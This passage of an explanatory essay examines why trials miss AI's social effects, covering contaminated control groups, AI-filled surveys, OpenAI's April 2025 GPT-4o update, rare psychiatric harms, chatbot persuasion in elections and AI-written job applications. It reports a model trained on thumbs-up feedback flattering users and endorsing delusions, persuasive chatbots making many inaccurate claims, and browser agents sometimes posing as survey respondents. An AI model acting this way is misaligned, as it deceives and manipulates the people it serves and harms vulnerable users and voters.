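### Control groups that use AI anyway

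A trial also loses information when people use AI on work they are supposed to do without it, which researchers call contamination. This was rare in METR's first trial, where researchers found three cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings. However, programmers could still use search engines in the tasks without AI, and some search engines rely on AI.

In the ChatGPT trial, about 81% of the people who completed the two-week condition followed the rules throughout. The browser extension could detect ChatGPT messages from any device, but not the use of a rival company's app on a phone. Participants who broke the rules made the two groups more alike, so the effect of fully giving up AI may be somewhat larger than the estimate.

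Contamination is a bigger problem for trials that assign people to use AI, because many people in the control group already use it. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), the researchers told the comparison group to use AI as usual. Ibrahim and colleagues' "no-AI" group received no task between the first and last surveys, so members who already used ChatGPT at home could keep using it.

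Suppose using a chatbot raises loneliness by 0.20 standard deviations, and 60% of the control group already uses it. If everyone in the treatment group uses it, the trial compares 100% use with 60% and measures an effect of 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 standard deviations. Researchers would need about six times as many participants to detect this smaller effect as reliably as the full one. As adoption in the control group approaches 100%, the measured effect approaches zero, however harmful the chatbot is.

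### Surveys answered by AI

Most of these trials measured loneliness with questionnaires, and Zhao, Ibrahim and Guingrich all recruited through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. Participants on such platforms can have AI write their answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online said they had seen some written by AI. Most of the 44 excluded such answers, but about one in seven kept at least some without marking them.

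Researchers often include attention checks, questions that a careless respondent will get wrong. These no longer offer much protection, because AI models pass them almost every time in experiments cited in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026). *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested AI agents that can operate a web browser. The agents often, but not always, identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people.

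If AI answers a fifth of the questionnaires in both groups of a trial, and its answers are unrelated to the treatment, the measured effect shrinks by a fifth. In a withdrawal trial, the distortion can differ between groups, because the control group can still use AI while the people who have given it up should be answering for themselves. If AI filled in 5% of the control group's questionnaires and reported one standard deviation more loneliness than those people felt, the control group would appear 0.05 standard deviations lonelier than it really was, which is half the effect that Zhao and colleagues estimated. There is no evidence that this happened in their trial, and AI that reported too little loneliness would instead have hidden part of a real effect.

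## A ChatGPT update that passed its user tests, and harms too rare for a trial

Technology companies run their own randomized trials, called A/B tests, in which they give a random group of users a new version of a product and compare them with users of the old one. OpenAI ran one before it updated ChatGPT in April 2025. Users liked the new version and OpenAI released it to everyone, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

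### The April 2025 update

At the time, ChatGPT ran on a model called GPT-4o. OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring those answers, and making answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and newer data. One change added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the combination weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

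Before the release, offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts without real users, generally looked good, and the A/B test seemed to show that users liked the model. Some expert testers, whose job is to talk to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy, and none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the impressions of a few testers and released the update.

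*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In the A/B test, users preferred the updated ChatGPT's answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the update was too prone to prolonging conversations and praised users excessively.

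The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback.

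Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was one of the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. A study of users' mental health before and after the withdrawal would therefore compare one sycophantic version with another.

### Why an A/B test can favour a harmful change

The test measured approval and usage, and a change can raise both while harming some users. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the randomization failed.

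Suppose a million people get a new version, and 1,000 of them come to believe that the chatbot has chosen them for a secret mission and start talking to it for five hours a day instead of half an hour. This adds about 16 seconds to average daily use per person, so the worst outcomes count in the new version's favour. If all 1,000 hated the new version, its approval rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a slight preference among everyone else would outweigh that.

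Experiments confirm that people can prefer answers that are bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who talked to a sycophantic AI rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. They were also less willing to repair a conflict with another person. Part of this harm falls on that other person, who is not in the test, so users' ratings cannot capture it.

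In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions received more thumbs-ups than the baseline. This is a correlation, and the researchers mostly measured potential for harm because they could rarely see what users did next.

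A thumbs-up can also miss harms that develop slowly, because it records a reaction to a single answer. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who gradually develop delusions or reach a suicidal crisis over days or weeks.

### What OpenAI changed in its testing

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even if the A/B test looked good. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and let some volunteers try new models early. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the company added emotional reliance and emergencies such as psychosis or mania to its standard safety tests for future models.

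These tests score the model's answers. In more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, an automated grader judged that a new version of GPT-5 followed OpenAI's rules 92% of the time, up from 27% for the previous version. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so neither figure describes ordinary use. Better answers should help, but the tests don't measure whether fewer people become ill.

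Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company still sought to increase usage that October, when an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### How many users show signs of a crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI also estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, so these shares correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

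OpenAI warns that a system able to find most cases of something so rare will also flag some people wrongly. If 3 in 10,000 users really showed signs of psychosis, and the system caught all 3 and wrongly flagged another 4, the measured rate would be 7 in 10,000, or 0.07%.

Even a perfect count of users with psychosis or suicidal thoughts would not measure ChatGPT's effect, because people also experience both without chatbots. HealthDay's *Incidence of Psychotic Disorders Higher in More Recent Birth Cohorts* (2026) describes a study of 12.2 million people in Ontario, of whom roughly 1 in 100 had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Any product as popular as ChatGPT will have some such people among its users.

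OpenAI's figure is compatible with ChatGPT increasing, decreasing or not changing the number of people who show signs, because the effect depends on what share of the same people would have shown them without ChatGPT. If that share is also 0.07%, the effect is zero. If it is 0.06%, ChatGPT accounts for 80,000 of the people who show signs each week, and if it is 0.08%, ChatGPT prevents signs in 80,000 people each week.

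Trends over time don't settle the matter either. In Ontario, new psychotic disorders among people aged 14 to 20 became 60% more common between 1997 and 2023, but ChatGPT wasn't released until November 2022. Researchers who find a further rise will have to work out how much of it would have happened without ChatGPT.

### How large a trial would have to be

For outcomes this rare, a trial has to be enormous. A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there is none. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, each group then needs about

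n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁) ] / (p₁ − p₀)²

people, where p₀ is the share of the control group with the outcome and p₁ is the share of the treatment group. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 1 to 2 cases per 10,000, the square bracket is about 0.0003 and the squared difference is 0.00000001, so n is 7.84 × 30,000, or about 235,000.

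| Cases per 10,000 without the chatbot | With it | People needed per group | Extra cases among a billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 235,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 780,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 16.5 million | 10,000 |

The two-week withdrawal trial of ChatGPT users, which found a small average effect on loneliness, had 625 participants. If a harm affects 1 in 10,000 users, researchers should expect 0.06 cases in a group that size.

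Average scores hide rare harms almost completely. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used repeated surveys of US adults to imitate a randomized trial. People who used AI several times a week or more later scored 0.18 points lower on a 27-point depression scale than other people, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.94 to 0.59. If AI made 1 user in 10,000 worse by 10 points, the average would rise by only 0.001 points. The interval is also consistent with a 10-point worsening in almost 6% of frequent users, if the rest are unaffected. Perlis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude harm to vulnerable people. Only 3,109 of their 19,099 participants answered the follow-up, and the last survey was in January 2025, before the GPT-4o update.

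An AI company has enough users for a much larger trial. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania each week, OpenAI would need about 2.4 million people per group, or 0.3% of its users, to detect that a version of ChatGPT raised this share by a tenth. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress in spring 2025, so it could not have measured this outcome in its A/B test. Comparing two versions would also fail to reveal any harm that both cause.

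### What drug safety does about rare harms

Drug regulators have the same problem. If nobody in a trial of 3,000 people has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. Regulators therefore keep looking for harms after a drug goes on sale.

Drug regulators start with reports of suspected reactions from doctors and patients, which staff check for patterns. This works best when the reaction rarely occurs without the drug. Doctors connected thalidomide, a sedative sold in the late 1950s, with babies' limb defects largely because those defects were so unusual. Psychosis is much more common and has many causes, so a single report provides little evidence that AI caused it. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposes adapting the Yellow Card scheme, the UK's system for reporting drug reactions, to mental health harms from AI.

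Reports don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. Researchers calculate rates from registries, which list everyone with a certain disease or treatment and record what happens to them. Pharmacies record who receives a drug, but hospitals have no comparable record of who uses a chatbot, or how much.

Self-controlled designs need only people who had the bad outcome. Researchers compare how often it occurred while each person was exposed and while the same person was not, so stable differences between people, such as genes or childhood, cancel out. Suppose 200 people were each admitted to hospital with psychosis once in the same year, and each used a chatbot heavily for three months of that year. If heavy use makes no difference, about 50 of the admissions should fall in those months. If 80 fall in them, the monthly rate is twice as high during heavy use (80/3 against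 120/9). A trial would need 470,000 people to detect a doubling of risk from 1 in 10,000.

The weakness of this design is that the illness can cause the exposure. Someone entering a manic episode may stop sleeping and chat all night, so heavy use would precede admission even if the chatbot did no harm. The case report *You're Not Crazy* describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who was taking a stimulant for ADHD and had just been through a 36-hour sleep deficit. If chatbot use and sleep loss occur together, the design cannot separate their effects.

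### Early evidence from patients and health records

A support group, the Human Line Project, collected online accounts from people who believed that a chatbot had harmed them or someone they knew. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these accounts. Clinicians identified delusions in 102, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. Four accounts described a suicide.

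Most of the harms that people dated began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that the GPT-4o update came in April, but also that chatbot use was growing. The survey opened that August, and people may be more likely to report recent events, which could also produce a peak in those months. The researchers treat the accounts as an early warning and draw no conclusion about how common such harms are or what caused them.

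Searching health records avoids relying on people to come forward. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a Danish study in which psychiatrists searched the notes of 53,974 patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They judged that 38 patients had used chatbots in ways that may have harmed them, including 11 with delusions. Another 32 had used them in ways that seemed constructive. The search probably missed many users because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Mentions may also have increased partly because staff became more aware of the issue.

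The psychiatrists stress that their study cannot establish causation. But an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), states that chatbot use "directly led" to worse mental health.

*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. It found 28 patients whose psychosis seemed to involve conversations with AI. In 18 of them, AI appeared to have amplified an existing problem. Seventeen were in their first psychotic episode, so a trial that recruited only people already known to have psychosis would miss patients like them.

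Most of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers link this timing to that model's sycophancy. But more than half of the 40 months searched also came after the release, so a constant rate would have put most cases there too, even before allowing for growth in ChatGPT's use.

Neither record search compared each patient's periods of heavy use with the same patient's periods of light use. AI companies could supply the dates of those periods from their logs, but someone would have to link them to hospital records with the patients' consent.

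Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) reports that John Torous, a Boston psychiatrist who specializes in psychosis, expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but it never came. This is some evidence against a very large effect, but weaker evidence against a small one, because 10,000 extra cases among a billion users would mean only ten in a city with a million users, spread across its hospitals and clinics.

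## AI persuasion experiments and election results

An election result depends on the average effect across voters, unlike a rare psychiatric harm, which a trial's average can hide. A shift of a few tenths of a percentage point can decide a close election. Researchers have run large trials in which chatbots argue about politics and found effects many times that size, but they measured these effects on individuals who had agreed to talk.

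### What the trials found

Two papers on AI persuasion came out in December 2025. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. On average, the persuasive chatbots moved agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimate that a chatbot using every technique they tested would move people by 15.9 points, and those who had disagreed at the start by 26.5.

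The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In the most persuasive set-ups, they made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and almost 30% of them were inaccurate.

In the other paper, by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump two months before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

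Later trials in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The AI's advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured actions as well as opinions. In its two experiments, with 14,779 UK adults, a chatbot raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the effect on opinions was almost unrelated to the effect on signing, with a correlation of 0.05. Trials that measure only opinions may therefore be a poor guide to actions such as voting.

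Most of the effect on opinions fades. After a month, 36% to 42% of it remained in the *Science* study, and about a third in the US election study. In the study that tested AI against debaters, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when participants were contacted again five to ten months later. Even so, participants' desire to please researchers can't easily explain an effect that lasts this long.

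Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a neutral chatbot for voters considering California's November 2024 ballot measures. They randomly gave voters either the chatbot, which drew on the official voter guide, or an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot helped people answer in-depth questions, but had no clear effect on their reported turnout or vote choice.

### From a conversation to a vote

People can move on a 100-point scale without changing their vote. For example, a Trump supporter whose preference for Harris rises from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump. Lin and colleagues therefore also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. David Rand, a senior author of both December papers, said in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that about one in 25 Americans switched, as did about one in ten Canadians and Poles. He added that intentions are not the same as votes.

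Everyone in that trial had the conversation, but most voters never would. If a conversation changes the vote of 4% of those who have it, and 2% of voters have one, the direct shift is 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.0008, or 0.08 percentage points. The gap between the candidates changes by twice as much, 0.16 points, because each switch moves a vote from one to the other. If the conversations take place a month before the election and a third of the effect lasts until election day, the direct shift is about 0.03 points.

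Chatbots shift an election result less if both campaigns use them than if only one does. Suppose one campaign's chatbot reaches 2% of voters, its opponent's reaches 1.5%, and each shifts the voters it reaches by 4 percentage points. The net shift is then 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02 points. The trials don't measure this offsetting effect because each participant heard only one side.

Participants in these trials were also paid. In the *Science* study they could stop after two exchanges without losing pay, but they stayed for seven on average, so many seem to have found the conversation interesting. However, they had already signed up for a study, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would keep up such demanding conversations in everyday life.

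Campaigns' experience supports that doubt. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters it considered undecided, to help the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Just over 10,000 of them, or about 0.9%, replied (Wisconsin Public Radio, *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). Taylor won easily, and would have gained about 400 votes from the texts if every reply had led to a conversation as persuasive as those in the US trial.

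Defend Our Courts did not randomize who received its texts, so their effect can't be estimated from the election result. Randomizing them would hardly have helped, because a gain of 400 votes among 1.1 million people is 0.036 percentage points, and a trial would need about 30 million voters per group to detect it, several times the population of Wisconsin. A campaign could instead randomize only the people who reply, giving half of them a conversation about another topic. About 2,450 people per group would then be enough to detect a 4-point effect, provided they all reported afterwards how they had voted.

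Vector Political, an AI texting firm, reports a similar yield. One of its partners told WNYC that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one per hundred texts (*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). The partner also said that 5% to 10% of people respond. Both figures could be true if the firm texts each person several times.

Reaching people also costs money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading a voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching them, compared with $100 for traditional methods. This saving would help a campaign but would not transform an election, and the paper concludes that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial persuasion threat to democracies.

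### The 2026 midterms

*Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) describes a growing number of campaigns using AI agents before the US midterm elections of November 2026 to text voters, record what they care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Campaigns also spent at least $137 million on AI-generated ads, according to a New York Times figure cited in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026). Many people had feared deepfakes, realistic fake recordings of real people, but by late October Harvard's Ash Center had found no standout case of one significantly misleading a group of voters. That is evidence against a spectacular deception, but it doesn't rule out a shift of 0.08 points, which would not have produced a news story.

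*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the election. It also reports an analysis of Grok and ChatGPT logs in which 5% to 18% of queries were political. Most of these were requests for facts, such as the date of the election, and far fewer were requests for advice on whom to vote for.

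In an audit that Bode and Groome describe, chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote, and who was eligible, were correct about 92% to 95% of the time, and less often in Spanish than in English. If everyone in Pew's 8% asked one such question, roughly one adult in 200 got a wrong answer. The audit doesn't show how many of them would have missed their chance to vote, or how many would have been misinformed without a chatbot. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) found that chatbots also recommended candidates.

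None of this gives an estimate of AI's effect on the results.

### Influence that the trials cannot detect

The persuasion trials test chatbots that researchers have told to argue for one side. Most people use assistants without such instructions, and use them for years. These assistants could still influence them if their answers consistently favour one side, even slightly.

The effects of a small lean in an AI's answers could add up. If everyday answers moved a user by 0.1 points a week on a 100-point scale, and about 14% of each week's shift were permanent, the user would have moved by 0.7 points after a year and 3.6 after five. The 14% is the share of the effect that remained after five to ten months in the longest follow-up of a persuasion trial. A one-week trial would need about 350,000 people per group to detect the weekly shift, assuming scores have a standard deviation of 15 points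 after adjusting for participants' earlier answers. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers have generally accepted that the effects of partisan media build up in this way. But users may stop responding to an argument after hearing it many times.

Everyday use may also simply inform people. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) concluded from a study in the UK that *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*.

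Trials that only measure opinions can also miss an effect on turnout. In the petition experiments, the chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who didn't support the cause, but gained signatures mostly from people who already did. A chatbot that gets existing supporters to vote could change an election result without changing anyone's opinion. If those supporters also got their friends to vote, as in Facebook's 2010 experiment, the effect on the population would be larger than the effect on the chatbot's users.

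Other effects reach people who never use a chatbot. A journalist who asks an assistant to explain a tax plan may pass on the assistant's emphasis to thousands of readers. A candidate who learns from AI text conversations with voters that they care most about rent may rewrite every speech. These effects reach both the treatment and control groups in a trial, so they cancel out when the trial compares the two.

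### When every voter hears the same lean

If all the main assistants favour the same side, researchers have no unaffected voters to compare users with. Suppose two parties would each get 50% of the vote without AI. Assistants move 1% of their users from party B to party A, and 0.5% of non-users indirectly, through journalists and friends. If 60% of voters use an assistant, party A gains 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 percentage points.

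Comparing users with non-users would show a gap of only 0.5 points, even if the two groups were otherwise identical. Once everyone uses an assistant, this comparison is impossible. Asking a few users to stop for a month would reveal little, because they would keep most of the opinions they already formed.

Researchers could compare elections before and after AI assistants became common, but parties often gain or lose several points for other reasons. Foreign elections are of little use as a comparison, because voters in many countries use the same few models.

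Tests can partly show whether the models share a political lean. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish study that asked several leading chatbots to take positions on statements from election questionnaires and concluded that the chatbots were politically biased. The news site Hvylya reports that, in tests by the Financial Times, Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left.

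Differences like these make a trial possible. Researchers could randomly assign people to Grok or ChatGPT for a year and compare their opinions. If Grok moved its users one point right and ChatGPT moved its users one point left, the trial would find a two-point gap. But it would miss any effect the two share, such as making all their users more moderate.

### The claim that chatbots moderate opinion

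In March 2026, the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch argued in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* that chatbots do have this common effect. He tested popular chatbots using tens of thousands of survey responses about policy and society, and all of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions. According to MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?*, the responses came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans.

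Kotran, who works in AI education, suggests that people who ask a chatbot instead of scrolling through a feed could get better information because of how the companies make money. Social media companies profit from attention, which extreme posts attract, whereas AI companies' most important customers are businesses that need accurate answers.

A critic in UnHerd (2026) called Burn-Murdoch's analysis "at best, questionable". The analysis measures which way a chatbot steers a conversation, so treating it as evidence about voters assumes that users' views shift the same way. It also assumes that people discuss the survey's subjects with chatbots, but most of the political questions in the chatbot logs asked for plain facts.

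The test conversations must also resemble real ones. A chatbot may challenge an extreme opinion in a short test but give way to a user who argues for weeks, especially if its developer has trained it to please users, as OpenAI did by accident in April 2025. For the country to become more moderate, people would also have to use chatbots instead of social media. If they spend as long on their feeds as before, or if the feeds become more extreme as moderate people leave, the benefit could disappear.

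Chatbots that moderate voters' views can also shift the average view left or right. For example, suppose the average voter is at 5 on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), and chatbots move everyone a tenth of the way towards 4.5. Voters end up 10% less spread out, which would count as less polarization, but the average also moves left, to 4.95. Some people might welcome the reduced polarization while others object to the leftward shift.

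## AI-written job applications

AI can't get every applicant the same job, so when it improves one applicant's letter, somebody else's chances usually fall. The other applicants' losses are a general-equilibrium effect, because they arise from the way hiring adjusts when many people use AI. A trial that compares applicants with and without AI help doesn't subtract these losses from the gain to those who had help.

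### The gain from help with a résumé

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) describes an experiment with 480,948 people who were joining an online labour market in June and July 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A random half got software that underlined errors and suggested clearer wording as they wrote their profiles, which served as their résumés. Among people whose profiles the platform approved, those with the software were 8% more likely to find work by mid-August (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%).

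They had not applied for more jobs or asked for higher wages, so the gain seems to have come from how employers responded to the writing. Employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired, rating them 8.84 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.835 for the control group.

The experiment doesn't show whether employers on the platform hired more people in total. Van Inwegen and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect little harm to other newcomers because newcomers also compete with established freelancers. If the people who got help took jobs from established freelancers, the 8% estimate of their gain is right, but total hiring may not have risen. If they took jobs from the control group, the estimate is too high, because a 4% gain in one group and a 4% loss in the other would look almost the same as an 8% gain with no loss.

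### Ten applicants for two jobs

Suppose ten equally good applicants compete for two jobs, and the employer picks the winners by drawing two tickets from a hat. Each applicant has one ticket, and so a 20% chance of being hired. A writing tool gives its user a second ticket, but nobody can win both jobs.

| Applicants with the tool | Chance with the tool | Chance without it | People hired |
|---|---|---|---|
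| 0 | – | 20% | 2 |
| 1 | 34.5% | 18.4% | 2 |
| 5 | 26.3% | 13.7% | 2 |
| 9 | 21.0% | 10.8% | 2 |
| 10 | 20% | – | 2 |

The first person to use the tool gains 14.5 percentage points, but once all ten use it, everyone is back at 20%. The individual effect is 14.5 points, the general-equilibrium effect is −14.5 points, and the population effect is zero.

A trial that gave the tool to five of the ten would find a gap of 12.6 points, half of it a gain for the users and half a loss for the control group. A withdrawal trial would also make the tool look useful, because a person who gave it up while the other nine kept it would see their chance drop from 20% to 10.8%. Applicants would be in the same trap as the students who used TikTok but would have paid for everyone to quit.

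In real hiring, employers can leave a job unfilled, and better applications might persuade them to hire someone or help them choose the right person. Whether they do depends on what employers can learn from an application.

### Why a letter has to be costly

Van Inwegen and colleagues distinguish two reasons employers might prefer good writing. Clear writing may make an applicant's skills and experience easier to understand, in which case help with writing benefits employers too. Or good writing may be evidence of ability, which economists call a signal. The theory of signalling goes back to a 1973 paper by Michael Spence.

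Suppose a letter tailored to a particular job raises a programmer's chance of getting it by 2 percentage points. If the job is worth $100 to the programmer, the letter is worth $2. A strong programmer understands the job post at once and writes the letter in five minutes, which costs $1 of working time, while a weak one needs 20 minutes, or $4. Only the strong programmer has reason to write the letter, so employers can use tailored letters to identify strong programmers, even if the job involves no writing.

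Now an AI tool can write a tailored letter for either programmer in seconds. Both send one, so employers can no longer use the letters to tell the programmers apart. Once employers realize this, they stop favouring tailored letters. A strong programmer who still writes every letter by hand also loses the advantage, because employers can't see who used the tool.

A signal also has to be harder for some people to send than for others. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast episode with the economist Bo Cowgill, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a tribe that admits only people who have killed a lion. This test picks out tough people because killing a lion is much harder for everyone else. It stops working when the tribe gets guns, because people who aren't tough can then kill lions too.

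### A cover-letter tool on Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs, and freelancers bid for them with a price and a letter. In April 2023 the site introduced a one-click tool that writes a letter tailored to the job post. Only members on certain paid plans could use it, and employers could not see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studied 5.8 million bids for 114,244 jobs in the months before and after the launch.

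Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post, and used difference-in-differences to compare freelancers with and without access. Access increased tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations. It also raised the callback rate by 0.38 percentage points from a baseline of 7.37%, or about 5% in relative terms, where a callback is a private message from the employer. They call the callback result only suggestive, because small departures from parallel trends could explain it. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 a month before the launch, and they had to assume that its effect had already levelled off.

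The market as a whole changed much more clearly. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and its link with job offers disappeared. Even for letters written without the tool, the link with callbacks weakened by 36%, so freelancers who wrote their own letters seem to have lost some of the benefit of tailoring because other people had the tool. The link between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score, which reflects past jobs and reviews, grew 22% stronger. This may make it harder for newcomers to find work.

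Neither wages nor the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project changed noticeably. These findings come from comparing one market before and after the launch, with no similar market as a control.

Cui and colleagues point out that their callback estimate measures the benefit of having the tool in a market where many others already have it. As in the made-up town, any equal change to both groups cancels out.

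Freelancers with access submitted about 85% of all bids. If employers called back the same share of bids as before, the 0.38-point advantage would lower everyone's chances of a callback by roughly 0.85 × 0.38 = 0.32 points. Freelancers with access would then gain only 0.06 points overall and those without it would lose 0.32, but the estimated effect would still be 0.38 points.

### Simulating a market without signals

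Even if employers hire as many people as before, they may be hiring different people. Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this in *Making Talk Cheap*, using data on about 61,000 coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score applicants' letters on how well they fitted the job. Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher helped a freelancer as much as cutting the price by about $26. By spring 2024, the same advantage was worth about $15.

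A simple comparison of hiring before and after ChatGPT would not isolate the effect of lost signals, because AI may also have made freelancers more productive or changed which tasks employers outsource. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a structural model, a set of equations describing how freelancers and employers make decisions. They estimated it from pre-ChatGPT data in four steps:

1. They estimated the chance of being hired for each combination of price and effort. They measured effort as the time between opening a job post and applying.
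2. They assumed that freelancers choose the price and effort that pay best given those chances. From these choices they inferred each freelancer's cost of doing the job and ability, assuming that abler people find it less costly to put effort into a letter.
3. They calculated what employers could infer about ability from a freelancer's letter and price.
4. They used employers' choices to estimate how much they would pay for ability. One standard deviation more was worth $52.

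They then simulated the same market without letters. Freelancers could compete only on price, and employers had to judge ability from characteristics such as reputation. Everything else stayed as it was before ChatGPT.

| Outcome | Change without signals |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of freelancers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
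| Freelancers' total benefit | −4% |
| Employers' total benefit | Up by less than 1% |
| Combined benefit | −1% |

Able freelancers lose partly because they tend to charge more, which hurts them when employers can judge little besides price. Employers end up about as well off as before, because they hire less able workers but pay them less. Reputation is a poor substitute for letters in this model, because the characteristics employers can see explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

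The simulation is more extreme than what happened, since employers still gave letters some weight in 2024. Galdin and Silbert also inferred ability from behaviour rather than testing it, and someone who spends longer on letters may simply have more free time. However, they found that before ChatGPT, freelancers who had put more effort into an application were more likely to complete the job successfully, which supports their assumption.

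These results are compatible with Cui and colleagues' finding that hiring did not noticeably change. A 1.5% fall in the share of jobs filled would be hard to detect in a before-and-after comparison, and the total doesn't show which freelancers got the work. The two studies differ more on wages. Cui and colleagues found no change within five months, while wages fall by 5% in the simulation. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average winning bid did fall by about 5% after ChatGPT's release, from $113 to $108, but other changes over those years could explain that.

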